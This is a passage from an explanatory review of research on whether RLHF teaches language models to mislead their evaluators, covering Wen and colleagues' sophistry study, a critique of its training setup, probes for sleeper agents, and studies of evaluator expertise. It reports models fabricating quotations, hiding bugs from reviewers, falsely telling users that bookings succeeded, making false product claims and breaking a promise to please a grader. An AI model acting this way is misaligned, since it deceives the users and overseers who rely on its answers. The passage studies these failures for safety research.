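Although the researchers call the evaluators experts, they were not specialists in what they judged. In the reading task, about three quarters of QuALITY's questions are about fiction, mostly science fiction. Specialist knowledge could hardly help with those questions, so a reader's only advantages were care and skill at reading. The programmers were mainly students, but they were closer to experts in the usual sense, and some had entered programming contests.

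Three minutes was also very little time for the reading task. The average passage is 5,159 tokens, or roughly 3,900 words at the ratio of words to tokens that Pang and colleagues give. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English at 238 words a minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction. At those speeds, reading the whole passage would take about a quarter of an hour. In three minutes a person would read 710 to 780 words, about a fifth of the passage, with no time left for the question or the model's argument.

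When Pang and colleagues asked untimed readers how much of the passage a question required, between a fifth and a quarter of the ratings were for at least a third of it. On such questions, even a very good reader who skimmed for the relevant part would have had to rely partly on the argument.

The programmers had ten minutes, and the researchers disabled copying so nobody could paste the code into ChatGPT. In both tasks, evaluators did not know which model produced an answer, and no one saw the same question twice.

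Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one. Programmers earned more for being right with confidence:

| Programmer's verdict | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% confident | $9 | $1 |
| 75% confident | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

This scheme discourages noncommittal answers, as the researchers intended, but it also discourages people from reporting real doubt. A programmer who thinks the chances are even can expect $5 from claiming full confidence, $3 from claiming 75% and $2 from admitting to being unsure. Claiming full confidence pays best on average even when the programmer only slightly favours one verdict. Wen and colleagues warn that the confidence figures are not true probabilities.

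### Results

The evaluators judged both models' answers to 250 questions in each setup.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Overall error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
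| Evaluators whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |
| p-value for the average rise in error rate | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

Approval rose in every setup while correctness barely improved. The evaluators also became worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Before RLHF, the readers already misjudged about two in five answers. After RLHF with the task-specific reward, they misjudged more than half, which is worse than random guessing.

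The first two rows of the table also show where the extra approval came from. A wrong answer that an evaluator accepts adds to both the approval rate and the error rate. A right answer adds to the approval rate if the evaluator accepts it and to the error rate if not. So if the share of right answers stays the same, the increase in accepted wrong answers is half the sum of the changes in the two rates. Per 100 answers, evaluators accepted about 11 more wrong answers with the task-specific reward, 8 more with the general reward and 14 more in programming. These account for almost all of the extra approval with the general reward and in programming. With the task-specific reward, accepted wrong answers increased by more than total approval did, because evaluators also accepted fewer right answers.

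In the earlier worked example, greater accuracy more than made up for the lay evaluator's higher false positive rate, but in this experiment accuracy barely increased.

The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Each reading question had two possible answers, so both versions gave the same wrong answer and only their arguments differed. The rise of about 24 points in reading therefore measures how much more persuasive the arguments became. Programs can be wrong in different ways, so the programming figure reflects both better-hidden faults and a change in the kind of fault.

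These rates come from about 100 questions in each setup, so each increase has a standard error of roughly seven points. The increases of 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 points are all more than twice that.

The last two rows of the table bear on a different worry, that a few gullible people produced the whole effect. Wen's team compared each person's error rates on the two models and tested whether the average change differed from zero. The programming result barely passes the conventional 0.05 threshold, which is unsurprising with ten people. But nine of the ten got worse, and if each had been equally likely to get better or worse, nine or more would have got worse only about 1% of the time.

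Laziness doesn't explain the errors that the evaluators missed. Readers used their full three minutes for both models. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. But both groups were working close to their time limits, so the study can't show how many of the missed errors they would have caught with an extra hour.

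After the model was trained, readers accepted more wrong answers with 100% confidence, while programmers accepted wrong programs mostly with 75% confidence. Wen's team suggest that the programmers knew the problems were hard and hesitated to declare any program free of bugs. The programmers gave up money by reporting doubt, which supports this explanation.

### How the arguments persuaded readers

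One question was why a doctor could examine Parks, an alien in the passage, without becoming suspicious. The correct answer is that his species has almost the same anatomy as humans. Both versions of the model instead answered that his disguise was too good, and both supported this with evidence the researchers judged to be fabricated. The initial model's quotation ended in nonsense, and the evaluator objected that it did not support the answer. In the trained model's quotation, the doctor patted Parks on the back and pronounced him a fine, healthy specimen. The evaluator accepted this and wrote that the evidence "directly states" how good the disguise was, although the quotation does not mention a disguise.

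An evaluator can catch an invented quotation by searching the passage for it, but selective quotation is harder to detect. When asked who the Belphins were in another story, the trained model argued that they were aliens and quoted a real line about coming from beyond the stars. The correct answer was that they were robots. Finding that line would have made the wrong answer more convincing, and the evaluator would have needed to know the rest of the story to see the mistake.

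The trained model also contradicted itself less. On a question about how some robots felt towards humans, both the initial and trained models wrongly chose "neutral" instead of "protective". The initial model described the robots as programmed to be kind and helpful, which the evaluator recognised as an argument for "protective". The trained model quoted a description of machines moving in a regular, predictable and obedient way, and the evaluator who read this found the argument relevant and logical.

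Self-contradiction is a useful warning sign because a person can notice it without reading the passage. Evaluators with three minutes probably relied on such signs, and training removed some of them. But the researchers chose these cases as illustrations and did not count how often each kind of argument misled someone.

### How the programs passed inspection

The researchers found that, among incorrect programs, those from the trained model had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths a computer can take through the code. Both make a program harder to follow, so evaluators relied more on running tests.

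In one example of this failure, the problem gives a list of numbers, each either 1 or −1, and a series of queries. Each query specifies a range of positions, such as the second to the fifth. The program must print 1 if the list can be rearranged so that the numbers in that range add up to zero, and 0 if it can't. The correct output is 1 exactly when the range has an even length and the list contains enough 1s to fill half of it and enough −1s to fill the other half.

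The initial model's program sorts the list and then uses a small function, "check", which returns 1 if the numbers at the two ends of the stretch cancel out. It ignores the numbers in between. The program passed 58.3% of the full test suite, but an evaluator could find the mistake by reading a few lines.

The trained model's program has no such function. It sorts the queries by where their stretches end, keeps a running total along the list, and compares that total with a single entry, all inside nested loops. It does not account for rearranging the list. It also prints its answers in the sorted order, so they may not match the original queries. If a stretch reaches the end of the list, the program prints 0 without calculating anything. It passed only 26.8% of the full test suite, but every test that the evaluators wrote.

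Tracing the code by hand shows that a very simple test would have caught the fault. If a list contains just 1 and −1 and a query covers both, the program should print 1 because the numbers already add up to zero, but it prints 0. The evaluators evidently did not try a case like this. Tests whose right answer is 0 can easily miss the fault. For example, the program correctly prints 0 for a query that covers only the last number in the list.

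One program can't support a broad conclusion, but this miss seems to come from the choice of tests rather than from anything deep in the code. A more practised tester, who routinely tries at least one case for each possible output, might well have found the fault within the ten minutes.

The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one problem about selling cinema tickets, the initial model's program looked back one or two places in the queue even for the first customer. Wen and colleagues report that evaluators easily spotted this as an error that would crash the program. But Python counts negative positions from the end of a list, so the program would have read the last customer's entry instead of crashing. The verdict was right despite the mistaken explanation, and a study that records only verdicts counts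 this as a success.

### Training on correctness instead

To check whether the approval rewards were the cause, Wen's team also trained comparison models on correctness. The reading model was rewarded only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for code that passed every test in the suite. Evaluators then judged answers to 160 of the 250 questions.

Correctness improved this time. Approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had under the approval rewards. The researchers conclude that flaws in those rewards, rather than optimisation itself, led the models to exploit human weaknesses.

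The programming half of this comparison is more convincing. The programmers became more confident, and their confidence matched the truth more closely. In the reading half, the reward did not depend on the argument, so training did not favor good arguments. The model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and many evaluators chose "unsure". The study counts "unsure" as a rejection, so some of the errors that the readers apparently caught were ones they were unsure about.

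Wen's team also took the gain in correctness as a sign that their training code worked. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported major faults in the training setup that may explain much of the effect (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*).

### A detector that failed

If people cannot see an error in the text, software might find a trace of it inside the model. One possible tool is a probe, a simple classifier that takes as input a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, 2024) had reported striking success with probes on intended sophistry, using sleeper agents, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave on a cue. One such model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024.

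The researchers built the probe from as few as two short texts in which a user asks the assistant whether it is a helpful AI. The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Subtracting the activations for "yes" from those for "no" gives a direction, and the probe scores any new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction. The probe achieved an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt that triggered sabotage scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.3% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%.

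Wen's team applied a similar probe to their own programming model to see whether it could separate correct programs from incorrect ones. They replaced the simple direction with a small neural network and tried many settings and layers, but even the best result was little better than guessing. They conclude that unintended sophistry may be inherently different from the induced kind, and that a detector that works on one will not necessarily work on the other.

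The result fits the idea that approval training selects for errors without the model intending to deceive. In discussing later successes on larger models, *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) points out that such probes work when a model represents the truth but outputs something else. If a model writes a faulty program without representing the fault, the probe has nothing to detect.

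But the two tests were not equally hard. Anthropic's probe used only the prompt to detect whether a cue would set off the sabotage. The model represented that distinction so prominently that the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, and the researchers suspected that this was because of how they had planted the behaviour. Wen's probe had to detect whether a finished program was correct, and a small model may not represent that at all. The probe's failure shows that probing can succeed on sleeper agents and fail on unintended errors, but those errors may still leave a trace in the model.

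### Differences between evaluators

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two kinds of task and asked evaluators only whether answers were right or wrong. They also did not vary the evaluators' ability, so they suggest repeating the work with more and less capable people.

Differences between the programmers' and readers' results aren't evidence of differences in ability, because the groups judged different material from different models, with different tools and amounts of time. The programmers had lower false positive rates than the readers both before and after the models were trained, and their rate rose by fewer percentage points. In relative terms, though, the programmers' rate rose by 62%, while the readers' rose by 50% or 59%, depending on the reward.

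The changes within each person look more informative. Most evaluators got worse, so the harm was not limited to a few weak ones, and passing the screening did not protect people in general. This is useful evidence against the idea that ordinary competence is enough.

Chance could explain why 10% of programmers and 29% of readers did not get worse under the task-specific reward, so these figures don't show that some people are especially resistant. The 150 hours allowed little more than one verdict per answer, with each programmer judging about 25 programs from each model and each reader judging about seven answers from each model under a given reward. If training had harmed every programmer equally, by the average of 14 points, chance alone would make one or two of the ten appear no worse, and one did. The same reasoning predicts that around a third of readers would appear unaffected by the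 task-specific training. Under the general reward, more readers got worse than this reasoning predicts, so there is no sign of a resistant group there either.

The figures are also too coarse to rule out a few evaluators with real resistance, who could easily be hidden among those who were merely lucky. Wen and colleagues do not report whether the evaluators who made the fewest errors at the start had a smaller decline, and sorting evaluators by their initial scores would not settle the question. With only seven answers each, many of the best initial scores would be partly due to luck, so those evaluators would tend to score worse the second time even if training had changed nothing.

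## Whether the training setup caused the effect

The evaluators in the reading task had access to the whole story, but the models in training did not. This difference may explain much of why the trained model became more persuasive without becoming more accurate. Chandna and colleagues reported the problem on the forum LessWrong on 1 December 2025, and their critique is also in the ICLR 2026 programme. They had planned to extend the experiment to AI feedback and began by rerunning it. Their trained models gave a single letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions, which made them suspicious enough to check the code.

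### What the models could see

During training, the reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the language model's choice and argument, but not the story. It could therefore reward an argument for being fluent and consistent, but not for being true. The invented quotation about the alien Parks would score as well as a real one. This fault affected both reading rewards. The task-specific reward model had also learned from people's verdicts without receiving the stories they had judged.

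The language model that wrote the arguments, Llama-2-7B, received only the start of each story. The training code cut the text after about 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average passage. The model accepts up to 4,096 tokens, so it could have received about eight times as much text, though still not the whole of an average story.

To estimate how much this mattered, Chandna and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each question with both the full and the shortened story, and asked whether the shortened one settled the answer. GPT-4o judged it insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. It chose the right answer from the full story at least 92% of the time, so it understood most of the questions. The estimate may be somewhat high, because the instructions asked whether the shortened story settled the answer "unambiguously", and a story that doesn't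 can still contain clues that improve a guess.

Even so, accuracy had little room to rise. A model that answered every answerable question correctly and guessed on the rest would be right about 56% of the time, and this model started at about 52%.

The starting model also favored B. The copy that Wen and colleagues released from before the reward training chose B for 88.5% of questions, which they had not known. If the right answers are evenly split between A and B, a model that always picks the same letter is right half of the time. A reward model without the story provides no basis for penalizing that choice. Training could then only make the arguments sound more convincing.

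### The rerun

Chandna's team tested whether these faults mattered in one of the three setups, reading with the general reward. They first ran the original code and got much the same training curves as the original study, with the reward going up while accuracy fell slightly. They then made several changes at once:

- They gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model.
- They replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, which can take in about 128,000 tokens, because the full stories would not otherwise fit.
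- They rewrote the prompts. The language model now had to reason before choosing an answer, where previously it had chosen first and justified the choice afterwards. The reward model's prompt told it to give high scores to correct arguments for correct answers.

In a final run, they kept the new model and prompts but put the missing-story faults back.

| Run | Language model and prompts | Story available | Accuracy after training | Reward up and accuracy down? |
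|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup | Original | Opening only for the language model, nothing for the reward model | Slightly lower than at the start | Yes |
| All changes | New | Full story for both | About 70% | No |
| Faults restored | New | As in the original setup | Close to guessing | No |

Chandna and colleagues give the corrected run's final accuracy as 70% in one place and 72% in another, and its starting accuracy as either 36% or 49%. Guessing between two answers should give about 50%, so the 36% figure probably counts responses that stopped before reaching an answer as wrong. Early in training, the model sometimes ran out of space before answering because it now had to reason first. If so, part of the rise from 36% came from the model learning to finish its responses. It is safer to use the gain over guessing, which is about 20 points.

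This is good evidence that a model can learn to answer correctly when both it and the reward model have access to the story. The implications for ordinary human approval are less clear. The reward model had the full story, and the new prompts also describe a check that marks each quotation as verified if it matches the story exactly and unverified otherwise. The reward model therefore had much more information than a person who skims a long document before rating an answer about it. This makes the rerun somewhat similar to training directly on correctness, which also raised accuracy in the original study.

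People did not judge the corrected model's answers. About 30% of those answers were still wrong, and it is unknown whether they were more convincing than the wrong answers before training. Accuracy and the false positive rate can rise together, as in the earlier worked example.

The final run is the hardest to interpret. Without the full story, the model's accuracy stayed close to guessing, which shows how much it needed the text. But the reward hacking did not return, so the missing text alone could not cause it in the new setup. The older model, the original prompts or both must have contributed. Chandna and colleagues did not separate these causes, partly because each run with full stories took eight large GPUs about three days. They argue that the original result looks fragile either way, since it disappeared with a newer model and modest changes to the prompts. That seems fair, but their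 summary also describes the reward hacking as "entirely due" to the missing information, which the final run does not support.

Chandna's team also used a narrow definition in the final run, counting reward hacking as present only if the reward rose while accuracy fell. In the original study, accuracy under this reward fell only from about 52% to 50%, so a very small change in accuracy can determine whether reward hacking counts as present. A model whose accuracy stayed at 50% while its arguments grew more persuasive would not meet this definition, but it would be a clear case of unintended sophistry. Only human evaluators could have shown whether this happened.

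### Milder faults in the programming task

The programming setup also kept only the first 384 tokens of each problem description. This truncated about 35% of the descriptions according to the critique's summary, or roughly 30% according to its detailed analysis. The setup limited the programs to 384 tokens as well.

A program that runs out of space will usually fail both simple tests and get no reward, so training under the limit favors compact code. This might be why the trained model used fewer helper functions, and compact code would be harder to read even without any pressure to fool anyone. A model that sees only part of a problem might also add branches for cases that the missing text would have ruled out.

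Chandna's team did not repeat the training on this task with these faults corrected. They say they would be somewhat surprised if the faults explained most of the programming result, and the original study offers some support for that view. When Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing every test instead of two, the false positive rate rose much less. They probably used the same length limits for both rewards. If so, the limits alone cannot explain the difference, and the weak two-test reward is the more likely cause.

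### The original authors' reply

The forum version of the critique includes a reply from Wen's team that the ICLR version leaves out. The team describes the missing information as part of the design, because people who judge AI answers often have no time to check a long source, and a reward model without the source has the same limitation. Some judges in earlier oversight research, including the consultancy and debate study by Michael and colleagues, also had no access to the story.

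This is a reasonable defence of using an imperfect reward model, but that model only roughly imitates human evaluation. The evaluators in Wen's own experiment had three minutes with the story and could search it for a quotation. The judges whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model could not read the full story, but they had a tool that showed whether quotations were genuine. The reward model had neither the story nor a way to check quotations. The judges' lack of time also doesn't justify withholding the story from the model that has to answer the questions.

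On the second fault, Wen's team reply that truncation is common in popular training software, and that the largest AI companies may be able to afford training on long texts but many others cannot. They are probably right about truncation in general, but a developer who noticed that the model could not see the evidence for most of its questions would likely fix the problem or choose shorter texts.

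Wen's team also deny inducing the behaviour intentionally. They did not instruct the model to deceive, train it on deceptive examples or explicitly reward deception. They argue that loopholes in a reward do not make sophistry intentional, because reward models trained on human preferences have loopholes too. They are right that nobody designed this reward to produce fabricated quotations. But they had also claimed that the behaviour emerges from "standard, innocuous practices", and hiding most of the evidence from both models is hard to describe as standard. The reading result falls somewhere between unintended and intended sophistry, and Wen's team themselves call intentionality a spectrum in their reply.

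The two sides also disagree about whether the paper disclosed these features of the setup. Chandna and colleagues write that it never mentions them, which is only partly right. An appendix table lists what each stage of training received. For the task-specific reward model, it lists the question, the answer options, the chosen answer and the argument, but no passage, so a careful reader could have worked out that this reward model did not receive the story. But the table also omits the passage from the entry for the language model's own reward training, where the model did receive the opening, so a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand. The paper does not mention that the passage was truncated.

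### What the critique changes

Chandna's team did not repeat the human evaluation, so they have no evidence against the finding that skilled readers and programmers accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. An argument can mislead a reader regardless of how the model learned to write it. In the reading task, the training faults arguably make the evaluators' performance more worrying, because evaluators who had the full story were often persuaded by a model that had been shown only the opening in training.

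It is less clear whether the same numbers would hold for a model trained with the full story. A model given only the opening has to invent any evidence from later in the story, while one given the full story can quote selectively, which is harder to catch. The model with the full story would also gain more from answering correctly. The increase of about 24 points could therefore be too high or too low for such a model, although Chandna's team think it is probably much too high.

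The claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect loses the most support. In the reading task, the evidence comes from a setup that left the model little to learn except persuasion. The programming result is better supported, but it depends on ten evaluators and a reward calculated from two tests. Chandna and colleagues accept that approval training gives models an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt whether these experiments show how often that incentive has an effect when paid annotators supply the feedback.

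### Training on users' ratings

Other researchers have looked for misleading behaviour under different training setups. Models did most of the judging in these studies, so the results help show whether the training produces misleading answers, but much less whether skilled people would notice them.

Carroll, one of the critics, had earlier co-led a study of training on feedback from users instead of paid annotators. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users, received positive or negative ratings, and trained on the conversations with especially strong ratings. Language models played the users and gave the ratings, and another, GPT-4o-mini, scored most of the harmful behaviour.

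In one scenario, the user wanted the assistant to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant admitted the error. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. Other scenarios covered therapy-style conversations, advice about risky choices and political questions. In most scenarios, the starting model almost always behaved well, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

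In the therapy scenario, the researchers also varied the share of users who would reward harmful encouragement. Even when it was only 2%, the model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful plans, while behaving properly with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

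The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking scenario, this stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to steer users away from booking. This fits the earlier account that selection favours subtler errors.

These results show that training can lead a model to find and exploit a weakness in feedback. They do not show how common such weaknesses are, because the researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users and acknowledge that the ratings do not represent real users in every setting. Williams and colleagues also point out that their setup differs from ordinary RLHF, in which a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer and so can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. As with the simulated robot hand, expertise would not have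 helped users who could not see the failed booking.

### False claims by a shopping assistant

Missing information cannot explain all of the false claims in another experiment, because the assistant had sometimes been told the truth. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared small language models before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. The models acted as shopping assistants for customers who wanted a product with a particular feature but could see only the prices.

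The researchers controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest product. In a third of the 3,600 scenarios, the assistant knew the product had the feature. In another third, it knew the product lacked the feature, and in the rest it had no information either way. A language model then classified what the assistant told the customer. The results for Llama-3-8B follow.

| What the assistant knew | Claimed that the product had the feature, before RLHF | After RLHF |
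|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The bottom row is the most relevant to the dispute about the reading experiment, because the assistant had the relevant fact and still made the false claim about two thirds of the time. The researchers also asked the model multiple-choice questions to estimate what it treated as true. They concluded that it had not become much more confused about the facts, but that its claims followed them less closely. Lack of information did make the increase in false or unsupported claims larger, as critics of the reading experiment would expect. These claims rose by 64 points when the assistant had no information and by 56 when it knew that the feature was missing.

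Liang and colleagues also counted several kinds of misleading speech. One is paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression, as when a salesperson mentions a fund's strong past returns and omits its risks. Paltering became much more common after RLHF in the shopping scenarios, and its estimated harm to the value of evaluators' purchasing decisions nearly doubled. Paltering is hard to catch by checking statements one by one, since each may be accurate. An expert who knows what a full answer should include has a better chance of noticing what was left out.

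A language model applied these labels too, and the researchers checked its labels against people's judgments in studies with 1,200 and 300 participants. It matched the majority verdict 70–90% of the time, but the participants agreed very little with one another, so the counts of each style are less certain than the figures for false claims. The misleading styles also increased much less on a wider set of 2,400 scenarios, by about 8–10%, compared with 27–58% in the shopping scenarios. Because customers could not inspect the products, the experiment does not test whether people with relevant knowledge would have caught the false claims.

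### Acting on beliefs about the grader

Apart from selection, a model might learn what its grader rewards and act on that knowledge. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They looked for it in copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. o3 is far more capable than the models in the other experiments.

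A model whose goal is to satisfy its grader behaves the same as one whose goal is to do what its developers intend whenever the grader and developers agree, so the researchers made them disagree. They trained one copy of the model on invented documents, such as articles and memos, in which the automated grader rewards completing tasks regardless of the consequences while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained another copy on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants tasks completed regardless of the consequences. The documents described only these preferences and did not show AI systems acting on them.

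The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that couldn't be finished without a certain editing tool, but required them to promise a supervisor not to use it. The researchers measured how often each copy broke the promise.

| Stage of o3's training | Believed that the grader rewards completing the task | Believed that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

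Changing what the models believed about the grader changed how often they broke the promise, by 16 percentage points for the early model and 78 for the late model. The late model already broke the promise at about the higher rate before it saw any of the documents, so most of its change came from teaching it that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

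The researchers also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 sets of coding tasks. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and developers. How it chose between the preferences of other parties changed much less. This counts against the simpler explanation that later versions had only become better at learning from documents, because that improvement should have affected every comparison.

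Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably, and the trend comes from a single training run. No people judged the answers, and the documents described an automated grader. A model that learned to act on beliefs about its grader could in principle behave differently depending on whether it expected an expert or a novice to check its work, but this experiment did not vary the grader's expertise.

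## Studies that compare evaluators of different expertise

Several research teams have asked people with different levels of expertise to judge the same AI output. Their definitions of expertise ranged from a master's degree to decades in a pathology laboratory. In most cases, the researchers either instructed a model to produce the misleading material or created it themselves.

### Crowd workers and experts in 2023

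Two early papers tested whether crowd workers, a common source of human feedback, notice factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to sound authoritative or cautious, but did not tell them to make factual errors. Crowd workers marked the errors they found and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The three researchers then annotated 300 of the answers themselves and called these the "expert" annotations.

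| Tone of the answers | Crowd workers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error | Errors that the crowd missed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |

The last column follows from the other two if every error the crowd marked was real and the researchers' sample was typical. If some of the crowd's marks were mistaken, the crowd missed even more errors.

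The researchers found the most factual errors in authoritative answers, where the crowd found the fewest. Training on this crowd's approval would therefore tend to favour a confident tone whether or not the facts were right. But the table can't show how well experts resist that tone, because the researchers' own annotations are the answer key, so any errors they missed don't count. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and their main advantages were care and time rather than knowledge of the subjects. Each of their rates is based on about 60 answers at most, so the gap between 20.3% and 24.6% is roughly two answers.

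In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 everyday questions, sometimes correctly and sometimes with deliberate mistakes of a set severity, and edited the results by hand. Minor mistakes were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. Major ones included harmful advice, such as drinking ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. The judges were 377 crowd workers and 20 "experts", who each had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. The degree requirement is a measure of general education, and the researchers had removed questions that needed specialist knowledge.

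The judges compared answers in pairs, and Wu and Aji turned their choices into Elo ratings, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one answer beats the other. The table shows the win rates these ratings predict for a correct answer of about 100 words against a flawed answer of the same length, counting a tie as half a win.

| Flaw in the other answer | Correct answer wins, crowd workers | Correct answer wins, experts |
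|---|---|---|
| One minor error | 52% | 54% |
| Several minor errors | 58% | 69% |
| Several major errors | 59% | 83% |

The experts did much better than the crowd when the errors were glaring, but hardly better when the only error was one invented name or wrong number. This pattern would worry a developer who relies on experts because, as the earlier worked example showed, an advantage mostly in catching plain errors helps less once training has removed those errors and left the subtle ones. However, the experts judged only 200 pairs, and some kinds of answer appeared in as few as 28 of them. Only the difference for major errors is large enough to distinguish from noise.

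Crowd workers also favoured length. Their ratings imply that a long answer with several major errors would beat a short correct one 58% of the time, while the experts' ratings imply 31%. Someone might knowingly prefer a detailed answer despite its mistakes, so Wu and Aji also asked evaluators to judge accuracy separately. The crowd workers still rated short answers with major errors almost as accurate as short correct ones (955 against 963). Most of them apparently either didn't notice the errors or didn't check for them.

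### Self-declared expertise and persuasive technique

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) studied persuasion when an opponent can answer back. They had language models argue over four short detective stories with known culprits, one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each of 369 online participants read one exchange, but not the original story, and decided who was guilty.

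In most exchanges, the researchers instructed one side to use a persuasive technique. That side might frame its whole case around facts from its opening (anchoring), pad its arguments with extra words, use professional-sounding jargon, or rely on a logical fallacy. It accused the real culprit half of the time, so the researchers could separate the technique's persuasive effect from the merits of the case.

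Participants chose the first speaker's suspect 66.9% of the time when the first speaker used a technique and 49.7% of the time when the other speaker did. The average shift towards the speaker who used a technique was half this difference, or 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant individually.

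Participants also rated their experience judging and taking part in debates, and their familiarity with detective stories and with the technique they had just read. None of these gave consistent protection. People who knew detective stories well named the culprit 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who did not, but the researchers tested so many relationships that a result this weak could easily be due to chance.

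The best estimate is that familiarity with the technique had no effect. Each extra point on the seven-point scale multiplied the odds of siding with the manipulated side by 1.00, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.14. Over the six steps from the bottom of the scale to the top, however, that interval allows for anything from less than half the odds to more than double, so familiarity may have given a useful degree of protection that the study did not detect.

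Self-ratings may also fail to identify the people with real skill. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared how well different groups could tell whether "they" refers to one person or several. Crowd workers who had declared expertise in English scored 68.5%, compared with 69.0% for those who had not and 80.8% for students recruited locally. The paper suggests that the recruitment website had not clearly specified the kind of expertise. The participants in the debate study had rated themselves in a similar way, and nobody tested their skill.

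People who noticed the manipulation seemed less likely to be persuaded by it. After participants gave their verdicts, Liu and colleagues asked them which side had seemed more biased. The 88 people who correctly named the manipulated side had chosen that side in their verdicts 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else who read a manipulated exchange. They may have recognised the technique and discounted the argument. But because the question came after the verdict, some may have been more willing to call a side biased because they had already rejected it.

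These 88 people were no better at finding the culprit (52% against 51%). That makes sense if they were reacting to style. The manipulated side was right half the time, so distrusting it meant rejecting true accusations as well as false ones. Distrusting polished arguments helps only when wrong answers are polished more often than right ones.

Participants may have gained more from focusing on the right evidence. In a story about a stolen necklace, 29 of the 34 people who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons. Subject expertise provides a similar ability to recognize which evidence matters. However, the groups were small, and in the easiest story, people who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest.

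The size of the 8.6-point shift depends on how the researchers selected the manipulated exchanges. They kept one only if the technique had swung at least one of six language models towards the manipulated side and none away from it. They say they did not study whether training would teach models these techniques.

### Programmers reviewing AI code

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) used naturally occurring mistakes. An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true of a program's result and raises an error if it is not. The researchers selected short Python functions for which GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 had written both a right and a wrong assertion. OpenAI had trained both models partly with RLHF, so these mistakes resemble the ones that remain after approval training. The study had no earlier version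 of either model for comparison, so it can't show whether the training made the mistakes harder to see.

The 86 programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the wrong ones. They were about equally confident in both cases.

The hardest case involved a function that returns the elements two lists share, without repeats. The wrong assertion reported an error in correct output whenever a shared element appeared twice in the first list. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it. Like the sorting program described earlier, the assertion looks correct until someone tests it on a list with duplicates.

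Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience, Python skill, experience writing assertions or use of language models predicted accuracy. This is the closest test so far of whether senior programmers catch more of a language model's own mistakes than junior ones do, but it is weak and could have missed a moderate advantage. The programmers reported their own experience, and most had between one and ten years of it. Each person judged only about ten assertions, around half of them wrong, so individual scores were imprecise. The analysis was exploratory and combined accuracy on right and wrong assertions.

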